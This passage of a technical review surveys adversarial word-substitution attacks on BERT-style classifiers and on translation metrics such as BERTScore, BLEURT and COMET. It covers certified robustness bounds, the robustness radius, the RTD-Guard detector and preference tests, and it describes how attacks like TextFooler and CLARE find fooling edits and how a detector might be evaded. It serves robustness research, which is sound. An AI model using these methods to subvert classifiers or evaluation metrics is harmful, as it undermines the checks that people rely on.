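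Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|.

For a given network, this bound can't be tighter than the GBM bound, because it adds a nonnegative term to it. Any advantage of S-GBT must therefore come from how the extra penalty changes the trained network. The bound could be tighter if it used the actual gradient at x instead of M.

The paper gives a "certified robust accuracy" of 90.7% on Yahoo Answers, compared with 67.3% for GBM. Both figures are accuracies under an attack, so they don't guarantee that other substitutions would fail on the texts that withstood it. They also appear to be based on different selections of texts. The S-GBT figures cover only texts that the model labelled correctly before the attack, which is how a model with 63.3% accuracy on unedited questions can score 90.7% under attack. The GBM figures come from randomly sampled texts, apparently including those the model got wrong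 before the attack.

Multiplying each S-GBT figure by the model's accuracy on unedited text puts the figures on roughly the same scale. Each cell below gives accuracy under PWWS, the genetic attack and the HowNet attack, in that order.

| Dataset and network | S-GBT, as reported | S-GBT, as a share of all texts | GBM | IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional | 80.3 / 83.0 / 92.3% | 63.8 / 65.9 / 73.3% | 76.3 / 76.6 / 84.3% | 75.9 / 76.0 / 75.9% |
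| IMDB, recurrent | 86.1 / 85.6 / 92.4% | 76.1 / 75.7 / 81.7% | 76.8 / 77.8 / 84.3% | 67.5 / 67.8 / 67.6% |
| Yahoo, convolutional | 88.6 / 89.0 / 90.7% | 56.1 / 56.3 / 57.4% | 66.2 / 66.1 / 67.3% | 54.9 / 54.9 / 54.8% |
| Yahoo, recurrent | 88.0 / 87.5 / 89.8% | 58.4 / 58.1 / 59.6% | 67.0 / 67.0 / 68.6% | 47.3 / 47.6 / 47.0% |

On this scale, S-GBT scores lower than GBM in all 12 comparisons, mainly because the extra penalty lowers accuracy on unedited text. It beats IBP everywhere except on IMDB with the convolutional network. The reported gain of up to 23.4 points over earlier methods probably results from the different counting.

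### The robustness radius

A model counts as "not robust" whether it fails on one text in 10³¹ or after any single substitution. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) separates such cases with the robustness radius, the largest number R such that no combination of R or fewer substitutions changes the model's correct prediction.

Computing R exactly is too slow for long texts, but it can be bracketed. Any successful attack gives an upper bound, since an edit that changes four words proves that R is at most 3. For a lower bound, Yang and colleagues simply test every combination up to a given size. With n words and v candidates each, the number of texts with exactly r changes is

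C(n, r) · vʳ,

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r of the n words. For 20 words with five candidates each, that is 100 texts for one change, 4,750 for two and about 3 million for four. The next table shows the share of texts on which the label survived every combination. Each word had at most five candidates, which came from HowNet and had passed a word-vector filter.

| Texts and model | 1 change | 2 changes | 3 changes | 4 changes |
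|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences, BiLSTM | 64.0% | 42.0% | 28.0% | 22.0% |
| Film-review sentences, BERT | 80.0% | 60.0% | 43.5% | 32.5% |
| IMDB reviews, BiLSTM | 84.4% | 68.0% | 54.5% | – |
| IMDB reviews, BERT | 87.3% | 74.1% | 61.5% | – |
| SNLI pairs, BiLSTM | 43.1% | 23.1% | 17.5% | 15.4% |
| SNLI pairs, BERT | 28.6% | 12.0% | 7.6% | 6.4% |

These guarantees apply to an unmodified BERT and don't rely on loose bounds, but certifying one IMDB review against three changes took almost 1.8 hours on average. BERT was more robust than the BiLSTM on reviews but less robust on SNLI, where the attacker could edit only the second sentence, which averages eight words.

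Yang and colleagues also estimated the share of all permitted texts that a model labels correctly when up to a quarter of the words may change. They drew 5,000 random texts for each input, enough to put the estimate within 2.5 percentage points of the true share with a probability of at least 99.5%. For 90.7% of IMDB reviews, BERT correctly labeled more than nine in ten of these texts. Yet their own attack, which searches for edits that change few words, succeeded on 89.9% of reviews and changed only 2.9% of the words. Harmful combinations are rare but easy to find by search, so accuracy on random synonyms is weak evidence of robustness to an attacker.

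### Detecting replaced words

A defender can also try to detect edited texts without changing the model. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses ELECTRA, a language model trained to spot tokens that another model has replaced. The detector masks the five tokens that ELECTRA scores as most likely to be replacements, then queries the victim model on the original and masked texts. If the victim's confidence in its answer to the original text changes by more than about 0.3, the detector flags the text.

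In one example, an attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter" in a news item about an e-mail scam. This changed the victim model's label from science and technology to world news, with 54% confidence. Masking most of the new words restored the original label with 96% confidence. An unedited text usually keeps its label when a few odd-looking tokens are masked, because those tokens tend to be names or rare words that have little effect on the label.

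The table shows the share of adversarial examples the detector caught when its threshold was set to wrongly flag 10% of unedited texts. The attacked model was BERT.

| Texts | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 97.5% | 98.1% | 98.1% | 100% |
| IMDB | 98.5% | 98.1% | 98.0% | 96.3% |
| Yelp | 99.1% | 97.6% | 98.9% | 100% |

Earlier detectors did worse in most of these tests. On BAE's edits to AG News, a perplexity test caught 23.0%, and a method that swaps rare words for common synonyms caught 65.0%. The best earlier detector caught 91.4%, but it queries the victim model once for every word.

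A false-alarm rate of 10% is high for most uses. If one text in a hundred is adversarial, a detector that catches 97.5% of them will flag about 10 adversarial texts and 99 ordinary ones in every thousand. The attacks in this test were also not designed to evade the detector. ELECTRA is public, so an attacker could add a constraint that rejects any word ELECTRA flags, but Zhu and colleagues did not test this.

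### When the attacker uses other candidates

Most of the defenses other than RTD-Guard depend on a list of substitutes, and an attacker can use a different list. In the interval example, suppose training raises the constant in the score from −1 to 0.5. The range for s becomes 0.5 to 4.5, and the positive label is certified for "film", "movie" and "picture". An attacker with another dictionary tries "flick", whose vector is (4, 1). Then h₁ = 5, h₂ = 3 and s = 5 − 6 + 0.5 = −0.5, so the label changes, but the certificate is still correct because it never covered "flick".

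Jia and colleagues allowed up to eight counter-fitted neighbours per word, while TextFooler considers up to 50. In Bouri and Saoud's comparison on IMDB, SAFER, a defense designed to give guarantees, gave no measurable protection against TextFooler with its usual settings. BERT with SAFER classified 93.5% of unedited reviews correctly but only 9.5% of attacked reviews, slightly below the 10.3% for BERT with no defense.

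Adversarial training carries over better to other attacks, but not fully. On IMDB, Meng and colleagues' training on Geometry Attack cut that attack's success rate by 47 percentage points, TextFooler's by 24, and that of PWWS, which takes its candidates from WordNet, by 20. The attacks also use different search methods, which may explain some of this gap. On AG News, the training cut PWWS's success rate from 63.6% to 26.1%, so how much protection carries over also depends on the texts.

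GBM's penalty doesn't use a candidate list, which may help against unfamiliar substitutes. Bouri and Saoud report 90.6% accuracy for BERT with GBM under the same TextFooler attack. For S4, a different type of network, accuracy with GBM was only 52.6% against TextFooler. Turning the GBM bound into a guarantee would still require a limit on δ, and that limit has to come from a list of permitted words.

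Defenders can't solve the problem by listing more words alone. A longer list enlarges the boxes, which loosens interval bounds, and it adds more words that change the meaning. If "sappy" is a permitted replacement for "romantic", a classifier certified on a favourable review must still label it positive after the attacker has turned the praise into criticism.

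## Testing metrics with edits that should leave the score unchanged

An evaluation metric can also be the victim model. The tester rewords a machine translation (the hypothesis) without changing its meaning and checks whether the score falls. A lower score is an error, which matters because developers use metrics to compare translation systems and sometimes to train them. A system trained on a metric that penalizes harmless rewording may learn to avoid good translations.

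### Four metrics

BLEU, from 2002, counts the word sequences that the hypothesis shares with a human-written reference. Let pₙ be the share of the hypothesis's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference. The usual score is

BLEU = b · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4),

where b is a penalty for hypotheses that are too short. BLEU gives no credit for synonyms. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, give the example of the reference "people like foreign cars". The hypothesis "consumers prefer imported cars" means nearly the same but shares only one word with it. "People like visiting places abroad" shares two words and a two-word sequence, so it scores higher.

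BERTScore compares token vectors instead of words. The vectors come from BERT or a similar model, so they depend on the sentence around each token. If the reference has tokens r₁, r₂, … and the hypothesis has tokens h₁, h₂, …, each token is matched with the most similar one in the other text:

R = average over i of maxⱼ cos(rᵢ, hⱼ)
P = average over j of maxᵢ cos(rᵢ, hⱼ)
F = 2PR / (P + R).

F is the score that most people report. BERTScore involves no training on human ratings.

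BLEURT is a version of BERT trained to predict how humans would rate a text, given a reference text. Because human ratings are scarce, Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020), in *BLEURT*, first trained the model on about 6.5 million altered sentences from Wikipedia. They altered the sentences by using BERT to fill in masked tokens, translating them into another language and back, and deleting words. They also warn of "quality drift", meaning that a metric trained on ratings from 2015 may be unable to tell the best systems of 2019 apart.

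COMET, also from 2020, is trained on human ratings too, but it takes the source text as input along with the hypothesis and the reference. Its underlying model is multilingual, so it can compare all three.

### From a score to an attack goal

Most attacks stop when a classifier's label changes, but a metric outputs a score, so an attack on it needs a different stopping point. A fixed drop, such as 0.1, would not work for all metrics because their scores cover different ranges. BERTScore's values fall in a narrow range, and Leiter, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation*, mention a nonsensical output with a BERTScore of 0.74.

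Leiter and colleagues turn scores into classes. They score a large set of translations with each metric, then divide that metric's scores into equal-sized groups, such as thirds. An attack succeeds if it moves a translation from the top third to the bottom third. Search methods such as TextFooler's also need a confidence value to measure progress before the class changes, so they calculate one from the score's distance to the centre of each class.

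*Robustness Tests for Automatic Machine Translation Metrics with Adversarial Attacks* (Huang and Baldwin, 2023) instead rescales each metric's scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on ordinary translations. It counts an attack as successful if the score falls by more than one standard deviation.

Suppose a metric's scores have a standard deviation of 0.10, and the boundaries between their thirds are 0.56 and 0.64. The hypothesis "The council rejected the plan after a lengthy debate" scores 0.72. Replacing "plan" with "scheme" lowers the score to 0.52. The edit moves the translation from the top third to the bottom third, and the drop of 0.20 is two standard deviations, so the attack succeeds by either rule.

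The rules can disagree about other translations. With these boundaries, a translation that scores 0.65 falls into the bottom third after losing just over 0.09, which is less than one standard deviation, but one that scores 0.80 must lose more than 0.24. The class rule therefore requires a larger drop from translations with higher scores, while the standard-deviation rule requires the same drop whatever the starting score.

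### When the filter and the victim do the same job

Suppose the attack had replaced "rejected" with "approved" and the score had again fallen from 0.72 to 0.52. Both goal functions would report a success, but the lower score would have been correct. A similarity filter is supposed to exclude such edits by estimating how close two texts are in meaning. A victim classifier performs a different task from the filter, but a victim metric makes the same kind of estimate, often using a closely related model.

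Huang and Baldwin describe the resulting problem. Let y be the correct score for the original translation and y′ the correct score for the edited one. If the metric's score drops sharply on an edit that passed the filter, there are two possible explanations:

- y′ is close to y, and the metric is faulty.
- y′ is well below y, and the filter is faulty.

If an edit passes the attack's filter but lowers the metric's score, either the metric is wrong or the edit changed the meaning and the filter missed it. The attack's output doesn't show which. The second explanation is more likely than it would be for a random edit, because the attack tries many edits and keeps the ones on which the filter and the metric disagree. For example, TextFooler's sentence filter accepted "pompous" as a replacement for "powerful", an error that would justify a lower score from the metric.

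A better filter would help up to a point, but if a program could reliably tell whether an edit had changed a translation's meaning, developers would have good reason to use that program as the metric.

Attackers also have fewer valid edits to choose from with translation metrics than with most classifiers, because an edit preserves the label only if it preserves the whole meaning. In Leiter and colleagues' example, changing "Bill is rich" to "Tom is rich" may not affect the sentiment, but it makes the translation wrong.

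### Attacks built for classifiers, used on metrics

Leiter and colleagues tested whether existing attacks could automatically find weaknesses in metrics. They took German-to-English translations from the 2019 round of WMT, an annual machine translation conference. They kept the 440 translations that every metric in the study placed in its top third, then used BERT-Attack, TextFooler and TFAdjusted to try to push each one into the bottom third.

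BERT-Attack and TextFooler succeeded very often against metrics trained on human ratings, such as BLEURT and COMET. They succeeded less often against BERTScore and similar metrics, and least often against those that match words or characters, such as BLEU and chrF. They also had to change the most words to succeed against this last group. Leiter and colleagues found this surprising, because a synonym is enough to break a word match. A likely reason is that each replacement removes only a few matches, while changing a single word can change a trained metric's score a lot. TFAdjusted had low success rates against every metric. Its highest was 22%, against TransQuest, a trained metric that compares the hypothesis with the source rather than with a reference.

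These results would suggest that trained metrics are fragile, but only if the edits preserved the meaning. Three of the authors checked this by annotating 240 successful attacks. They marked each edited translation as equal to the original in adequacy, worse or considerably worse. On average, they judged about 9% to be equal. All three annotators rated the same set of 40 attacks on reference-based metrics, and only one attack in that set preserved the meaning according to all three.

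| Original translation | Change | Judgment of all annotators |
|---|---|---|
| This was a huge step for a cool season. | "huge" became "massive" | Same |
| "It is simply too early for that," says Axel Büring. | "says" became "states" | Same |
| Many participants practiced several hours a day. | "hours" became "calendar", and "day" became "dag" | Considerably worse |

Other edits changed "In Spain" to "Across Castellano" and "too early for that" to "too after for that".

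The annotators agreed well about whether the meaning had changed and less well about how much. Leiter and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect. On the shared set, kappa was between 0.30 and 0.37 for each pair of annotators when they used all three grades, and 0.64 when only "same" and "different" counted. One annotator repeated the task, and kappa between their earlier and later answers was 0.62 with all three grades and 0.88 with only those two. The annotators had no written guidelines, which may explain some of the disagreement about the grades.

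Leiter and colleagues ranked the successful attacks by sentence similarity and new grammatical errors, then drew 115 from the best tenth and 125 from the worst tenth. The 9% figure is an average over this sample, so the share for all successful attacks could be somewhat higher or lower. But the edits from the best tenth were only moderately better than the rest, so it is unlikely that most of the unsampled attacks were valid.

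Leiter and colleagues concluded that automatic attacks on evaluation metrics are "apparently not feasible" with these established methods. TFAdjusted produced the best edits but rarely succeeded, and the two attacks that often succeeded did so mainly by damaging the translation. Kanojia, Fomicheva and colleagues (*Pushing the Right Buttons*, 2021) had reached a similar conclusion about masked language models. They used a BERT-based tool meant to produce synonymous sentences, but it changed the meaning, so they moved its output to their set of harmful edits.

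This negative result applies to a strict test, in which any loss of meaning makes an attack invalid. A metric can also over-penalize an edit that does some harm, for example if people consider the translation slightly worse but its score falls from the top third to the bottom third. Detecting this requires measuring how much worse the translation became.

### Comparing the metric's drop with people's

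Huang and Baldwin asked people to rate the translations before and after the edit, and compared the drop in these ratings with the drop in the metric's score. They removed the similarity filter, leaving only a fluency constraint, which allowed an edit to raise the text's GPT-2 perplexity by at most 10. They expected that if an attack changed only a few words, the human ratings would fall less than the metric's score.

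In the example about the council, the metric's score fell by 2.0 standard deviations when "scheme" replaced "plan". Suppose that people's ratings fell by 0.3 standard deviations. The metric then over-penalized the edit by 1.7. If "approved" replaced "rejected" and people's ratings fell by 2.6, the same drop in the metric's score would be too small by 0.6. Sai and colleagues proposed a general version of this calculation in 2021, which Leiter and colleagues describe. If h is the human rating, f the metric's score, p the original text and p′ the edited one, the error is

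[h(p′) − h(p)] − [f(p′) − f(p)],

with both scores on comparable scales. A positive result here means that the metric lowered its score too much.

Huang and Baldwin attacked BERTScore, BLEURT and COMET using about 19,000 German-to-English translations from the 2012, 2017 and 2022 rounds of WMT. They ran a faster version of the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues, and CLARE without its similarity test. They also ran Input Reduction, which deletes the least important words one at a time, and DeepWordBug, which makes spelling errors. The table shows, for the three years combined, how often each attack found an edit that met the fluency limit and lowered the score by more than one standard deviation.

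| Attack | BERTScore | BLEURT | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLARE | 99.1% | 99.3% | 20.6% |
| Faster genetic attack | 74.4% | 77.1% | 11.9% |
| Input Reduction | 40.6% | 32.1% | 51.0% |
| DeepWordBug | 9.2% | 9.1% | 13.5% |

These rates don't measure over-penalization, because the attacks could change the meaning. For example, CLARE could replace "rejected" with "approved", and the attack would still count as successful. COMET's weakness to deletions is particularly hard to interpret, since deleting a word often removes information.

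Ten fluent English speakers then rated how much of the reference's meaning each translation expressed. They saw the original and edited versions side by side, in random order, with the changed words highlighted. Huang and Baldwin expected this layout to make people exaggerate the difference, and chose it because that would make over-penalization harder to find. The researchers also hid repeated items and deliberately damaged translations in each batch of 100, and discarded the roughly one third of batches in which the rater did not reliably distinguish the two. The final data had 10,080 annotations of 2,800 pairs, at least three per pair.

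In 25 of the 36 combinations of three metrics, three years and four attacks, the metric's score dropped significantly more than human ratings did. At the 5% significance level used, chance alone would produce about two such results if the true drops were equal.

This is good evidence that searches can find translations that the metrics penalize too heavily. It is weaker evidence of how the metrics treat ordinary edits, because Huang and Baldwin selected edits for their large effect on the metric and set no minimum for the drop in human ratings. This favours cases where the metric's score happened to fall too far. The drops in human ratings may also be understated. Huang and Baldwin standardized the metrics' scores on unedited translations but standardized each person's ratings over all the texts that person had rated, including edited ones. If the edited texts made those ratings more spread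 out, the human drops would look too small when measured in standard deviations.

The attacks also usually reduced the correlation between the metrics' scores and human ratings. It fell most on translations from 2022, which were better than those from earlier years. With CLARE and the genetic attack, the correlation fell by more than 0.2 for BLEURT and more than 0.4 for COMET. Both metrics were trained on ratings of earlier systems, and Huang and Baldwin suggest that this is why the metrics could not generalize to small changes in better translations. Sellam and colleagues had warned of this quality drift.

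Sentence length explains little of the effect. A single changed word might matter more in a short sentence, but the 500 translations on which people and metrics disagreed most averaged 19.5 words, only slightly fewer than the average of 21.9 for all the translations.

### Checking BERTScore against itself

Huang and Baldwin also ran a test of BERTScore that needs no human ratings. BERTScore can compare any two texts, so they used it to filter the edits for similarity as well. They looked for edited translations that BERTScore rated as very close to the original translation but much further from the reference than the original was.

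Let B be the BERTScore, o the original translation, e the edited one and r the reference, with all differences in standard deviations. An edit shows an inconsistency when

B(o, o) − B(e, o) < 0.3, and B(o, r) − B(e, r) > 0.4.

For example, suppose that one standard deviation is 0.02, and BERTScore gives these made-up values:

| Comparison | BERTScore |
|---|---|
| Original with itself | 1.000 |
| Edited with original | 0.995 |
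| Original with reference | 0.960 |
| Edited with reference | 0.950 |

The edit meets both conditions. The edited translation is 0.005 (0.25 standard deviations) from a perfect match with the original, but its score against the reference is 0.010 (0.5 standard deviations) lower than the original's.

Huang and Baldwin searched about 4,000 translations and found few such cases:

| Attack | 2012 | 2017 | 2022 |
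|---|---|---|---|
| CLARE | 3.68% | 5.78% | 2.55% |
| Faster genetic attack | 0.83% | 1.58% | 0.98% |
| Input Reduction | 1.28% | 0.23% | 0.38% |
| DeepWordBug | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The yield was low even though CLARE and the genetic attack searched more thoroughly than in the main study. BERTScore is fairly consistent by this test, but a consistent metric can still be wrong. For example, if BERTScore overrated the similarity of "rejected" and "approved" in every comparison, the test would not detect the error.

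An inconsistency also doesn't prove that the lower score was a mistake. If 1 − B were a true distance, it would obey the triangle inequality, so the distance from e to r could be no more than the distance from e to o plus the distance from o to r. Every case that meets the two conditions breaks this rule, but similarity scores based on cosines can break it through geometry alone. For example, suppose three vectors lie in a plane, with o at 40 degrees from r and e at 50 degrees, so that o and e are 10 degrees apart. The cosine between o and e is 0.985, only 0.015 below a perfect match, but the similarity to r falls from 0.766 for o to 0.643 for e. The test therefore shows that BERTScore's values can't be read as distances, but not which of the two comparisons was closer to human judgment.

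The same method failed for BLEURT, which gives a different score if the hypothesis and reference are swapped. Huang and Baldwin averaged the scores from both orders and tried 1,000 translations, but found no successful attacks. BLEURT gave much lower scores when the damaged sentence was the reference, so few edits passed the filter.

### Edits whose effect is known in advance

Another way to avoid the circularity is to choose edits that almost any reader would accept as harmless, such as changes to punctuation or capital letters. Kanojia and colleagues did this for metrics that work without a reference. They started from 3,550 translations into English that people had rated highly. Here are the scores that one TransQuest model gave to versions of a sentence about the 2014 European elections:

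| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Machine translation, unedited | 0.81 |
| "The" removed | 0.80 |
| Punctuation removed | 0.79 |
| Some words in lower case | 0.75 |
| "The" replaced with words such as "such" or "those" | 0.69 |
| Punctuation marks replaced with other marks | 0.69 |

The last two edits make the sentence awkward, so a small drop in score is reasonable for a metric that also measures fluency. Kanojia and colleagues therefore required only that harmless edits lower the score less than harmful ones, and the strongest models usually passed this test. The test needs no search or new human ratings, but it can find only weaknesses the researchers thought of beforehand.

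Spelling errors are another natural choice, because people can usually still understand the text. Vu, Moosavi and Eger (2022), in *Layer or Representation Space*, tested BERTScore by corrupting the reference in five ways. For "Now they have come to an agreement", the changes included inserted symbols ("c/o/me"), missing vowels ("grmnt"), keyboard slips ("agrrement") and phonetic spellings ("agrimand"). The fifth, the visual attack, replaced letters with similar-looking symbols.

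BERTScore was evaluated on how well it ranked translations, measured by Kendall correlation with human judgments. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings match perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation is more informative than a drop in the average score, because the average would fall even if spelling errors lowered every translation's score equally and left the ranking unchanged. In the visual attack below, each letter had a 30% chance of being replaced.

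| Model used for BERTScore | Layer | Correlation, clean references | Correlation, visual attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 9 (standard) | 0.318 | 0.033 |
| BERT-base | 1 | 0.284 | 0.174 |
| ByT5-small | 1 (standard) | 0.290 | 0.264 |
| ByT5-base | 17 (standard) | 0.319 | 0.061 |
| ByT5-base | 1 | 0.285 | 0.264 |
| ByT5-large | 30 (standard) | 0.319 | 0.036 |
| ByT5-large | 1 | 0.285 | 0.262 |

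With the standard settings, BERTScore could barely rank translations under the visual attack. BERT splits misspelled words into unfamiliar pieces or replaces them with a marker for unknown tokens. ByT5 avoids this problem by reading text byte by byte, but its larger versions also failed until Vu and colleagues took the vectors from the first layer. They suggest that noise builds up from layer to layer. Using the first layer lowers correlation on clean text by about 0.03.

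This seems to conflict with Huang and Baldwin's finding that DeepWordBug rarely lowered BERTScore by a full standard deviation. The results probably differ mainly because of the amount of damage, since BERTScore can tolerate a few typing errors and still fail on text full of them. Replacing 30% of letters affects most words, while Huang and Baldwin limited the rise in perplexity, which excludes heavily misspelled text.

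### Newer metrics and damaged references

The metrics that lead current comparisons are larger. They include xCOMET-XXL, a successor to COMET, and Google's MetricX-24-XXL. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) tested how metrics, including these two, react to errors in the reference, using 705 texts for each of three language pairs, from English to German, Chinese and Korean. For one kind of error, it reversed or deleted characters in 30%, 60% or 90% of the reference's words, as in "I ahve a book", and left the hypothesis unchanged.

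They argue that a metric should ignore such errors, but they count a violation only when the damaged reference leads to a higher score than the clean one. By that measure, all the metrics did well, with violation rates of 2% or less. However, the typing errors lowered xCOMET-XXL's score by an average of 0.326 on a scale of 0 to 1, and MetricX-24-XXL's by an average of 8.1 points on a scale of 0 to 25. If the score should depend on whether the translation matches the source, these are large errors, since neither the source nor the translation had changed.

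The heaviest damage may have made some references unreadable, particularly in Chinese, where each character carries more meaning. Kim and colleagues also had native speakers compare clean and damaged references, and the speakers preferred the clean ones in 99.8% of cases across all error types. This confirms that people noticed the damage, but it doesn't show that the typing errors changed the meaning.

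A metric that reads the source could use it to compensate for a bad reference, but COMET does this only to a small extent. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) tested the metric on 6,902 examples from 14 translation directions. COMET's average score was 0.88 with the correct source and reference, and 0.84 with the wrong source. With the wrong reference, it fell to 0.45, even though the hypothesis was still a valid translation of the source.

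### The same translation in another script

Converting a text to another script changes every character but should not change the meaning. Salvin and Hingmire (2026), in *Making COMET Comparable Across Scripts*, used software to convert translations and references in five Indian languages to the Latin alphabet. They had 1,400 human-rated translations for each language and assumed that the ratings still applied after the conversion.

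| Language | COMET, native script | COMET, Latin script | Correlation with ratings, native | Correlation with ratings, Latin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarati | 85.7 | 70.6 | 0.590 | 0.341 |
| Tamil | 84.9 | 77.7 | 0.629 | 0.240 |
| Malayalam | 84.1 | 70.1 | 0.651 | 0.460 |
| Marathi | 71.9 | 72.9 | 0.487 | 0.278 |
| Hindi | 71.8 | 68.3 | 0.422 | 0.230 |

The score of one Malayalam translation with a perfect human rating fell from 94.4 to 56.2 when the text was put in Latin script. Salvin and Hingmire trace the effect to the tokenizer, which splits Indian words in Latin script into more pieces, each carrying less information. Tamil needed 78% more tokens per word. Rescaling the scores can correct the averages but can't restore the correlation within a language, because that depends on the order of the scores.

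They also address the objection that rewriting the text might have made the translations worse, in which case COMET's lower scores would be correct. They reply that invalid ratings would have lowered every metric's correlation equally, but the correlations fell more for metrics that depend more on a language model. The evidence for this is mixed. COMET's correlations fell by 0.19 to 0.39 and BLEURT's by 0.09 to 0.19. But BERTScore, which depends entirely on a language model, lost only 0.04 to 0.06, no more than some metrics that just match words or characters.

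Salvin and Hingmire's stronger argument is that in Marathi, the worst translations gained points from the change of script and the best ones lost points. The score of one translation that people had rated 0 out of 25 rose from 36.6 to 62.7, and a change of script can't have improved the translation that much. Human ratings of the rewritten texts would settle the question, but they did not collect any.

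COMET did much better on ordinary rewording in Indian languages. In *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization*, Kulkarni, Yari and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 paraphrase human-written summaries in six languages. They kept only the paraphrases that two native speakers both approved after checking meaning, grammar, clarity and detail. These paraphrases and synonym replacements had little effect on COMET's scores, while shuffling the words of a translation had a much larger effect.

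This is consistent with Huang and Baldwin's findings, because Kulkarni and colleagues did not search for the wording that would lower the score most. Yang and colleagues found the same gap between random synonyms and ones found by a search when they tested BERT. Over-penalization is therefore a smaller risk for a developer who uses COMET to score ordinary paraphrases than for one who uses it to train a translation system, since training also searches for wordings that change the score.

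## Testing metrics with edits that should lower the score

A metric can also fail in the opposite direction, by giving a wrong text almost the same score as a right one. Suppose a translation has trade passing $814 billion a year where the reference has $100 billion, and every other word matches. A metric that compares words or token vectors may still give the translation a high score. This failure is called under-penalization, which means that the metric lowers its score for an error by less than human raters do.

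Under-penalization is easier to prove than over-penalization because the tester doesn't have to show that the edit preserved the meaning, as they would after swapping in a synonym. Changing $100 billion to $814 billion clearly changes the meaning, so the score should fall, and only the size of the drop is open to question.

Koch, Aßenmacher and Heumann (2022), in *Pre-trained language models evaluating themselves*, used a program to negate sentences in news texts and scored the negated texts against the originals. They expected the scores to drop sharply. The average score was 0.65 for NUBIA, a metric trained on human ratings, 0.77 for BLEURT, and between 0.81 and 0.86 for BERTScore, BLEU and two others. These results are limited because Koch and colleagues collected no human ratings, the program may have negated only part of a long sentence, and the metrics' scales differ.

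Their tests with increasing damage are easier to interpret, because the score should at least keep falling. When they repeated the end of a text more and more times, BERTScore fell to zero, but BLEURT levelled off at about 0.76. When they deleted more and more words, NUBIA's score fell to 0.24 and then rose to 0.36, even though only a few words were left. The NUBIA figures come from only 50 texts.

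### A paraphrase against a near-copy

A preference test avoids the question of how far the score should fall. The tester takes a reference r and prepares two other texts: a faithful paraphrase p that shares few words with r, and a near-copy q that contains an error. A metric m passes if

m(r, p) > m(r, q).

The result is the share of cases that the metric gets right, and random guessing would get half.

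Kaster, Zhao and Eger (2021), in *Global Explainability of BERT-Based Evaluation Metrics by Disentangling along Linguistic Factors*, took 1,452 sentences that professional translators had reworded as heavily as they could. They also made near-copies of the original sentences by shuffling the nouns. For "Shark injures 13-year-old on lobster dive in California", the paraphrase began "A 13-year-old is injured by a shark", and the near-copy had "dive lobster" in place of "lobster dive". The average word overlap with the originals was 0.49 for the paraphrases and 0.99 for the near-copies. The metrics gave the near-copies clearly higher scores than the paraphrases.

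Shuffling nouns is an imperfect way to introduce an error, because a reader can still guess what "dive lobster" means. Kaster and colleagues also used 100 examples from PAWS, a collection of sentence pairs that people have labelled as paraphrases or not. One near-copy reverses which of two companies bought the other. The metrics did better on these examples, scoring the paraphrase slightly higher than the near-copy on average. However, the PAWS paraphrases had a word overlap of 0.84 with the originals, compared with 0.94 for the near-copies, so a metric that relies on shared words was less likely to favour the near-copy.

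To measure this reliance, they fitted each metric's score with a linear formula:

m(x, y) = α·sem + β·syn + γ·lex + δ·morph + error.

Here sem is a human rating of how well the meaning matches, syn compares sentence structure, lex is the share of matching words in any order, and morph compares word forms. All the variables are in standard deviations, so the coefficients are comparable. On translations, BERTScore had coefficients of 0.61 for lex and 0.27 for sem, while BLEURT had 0.30 and 0.48. BLEURT's training on human ratings probably explains much of this difference. A metric that depends heavily on lex is likely to confuse "man bites dog" with "dog bites man", which contain the same words.

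### Twelve kinds of error

*MENLI* (Chen and Eger, 2023) extended the preference test to twelve kinds of error. Nine change the content of the near-copy by adding a noun or a negation, leaving out words, getting a number, name or pronoun wrong, or replacing a noun, verb or adjective with an unrelated one. The other three are shuffled words, a spelling mistake and a verb that doesn't agree with its subject. The paraphrases came from PAWS or from translating the reference into German and back.

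The table shows how often each metric scored the paraphrase higher, and how well its scores for individual translations correlated with human ratings in ordinary use. BARTScore rates a text by the probability that a text-generating model assigns to it. The last two rows show metrics that Chen and Eger built from textual entailment models.

| Metric | Right, all errors | Right, content errors | Correlation with ratings |
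|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 32.9% | 27.2% | 0.380 |
| BERTScore | 65.3% | 60.9% | 0.620 |
| COMET | 67.4% | 67.0% | 0.676 |
| BLEURT | 74.8% | 79.8% | 0.708 |
| BARTScore | 78.4% | 77.8% | 0.593 |
| Entailment, RoBERTa | 85.0% | 92.1% | 0.451 |
| Entailment, DeBERTa | 86.6% | 92.3% | 0.439 |

BLEU did much worse than random guessing because it measures word overlap, and the near-copy always has more of it. The figures for content errors are more reliable, because a near-copy with a single typing error may be better than a clumsy back-translation, so a metric that scores it higher is not necessarily wrong.

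Names, numbers and pronouns caused the most trouble. On these errors, most of the standard metrics were right between 29% and 70% of the time. BLEURT and COMET were right 80% to 100% of the time on missing words, added words and shuffled words. Here are some of the failures, with the scores from the RoBERTa entailment metric for comparison:

| Metric | Error in the near-copy | Metric's scores: paraphrase, near-copy | Entailment scores: paraphrase, near-copy |
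|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | George W. Bush becomes "she" | 0.980, 0.982 | 0.951, 0.000 |
| BLEURT | "Mali" becomes "Melissa" | 0.787, 0.834 | 0.983, 0.030 |
| BLEURT | 1.3 million deaths become 6.9 million | 0.682, 0.767 | 0.783, 0.000 |
| COMET | "is" becomes "is not" | 1.067, 1.086 | 0.974, 0.044 |

A metric may prefer the sentence with the error because it penalizes the error too little or the rewording too much. In the example about deaths, the main change in the paraphrase was that the number was written out as "one point three million", and BLEURT seems to have penalized this harmless change more than a false death toll.

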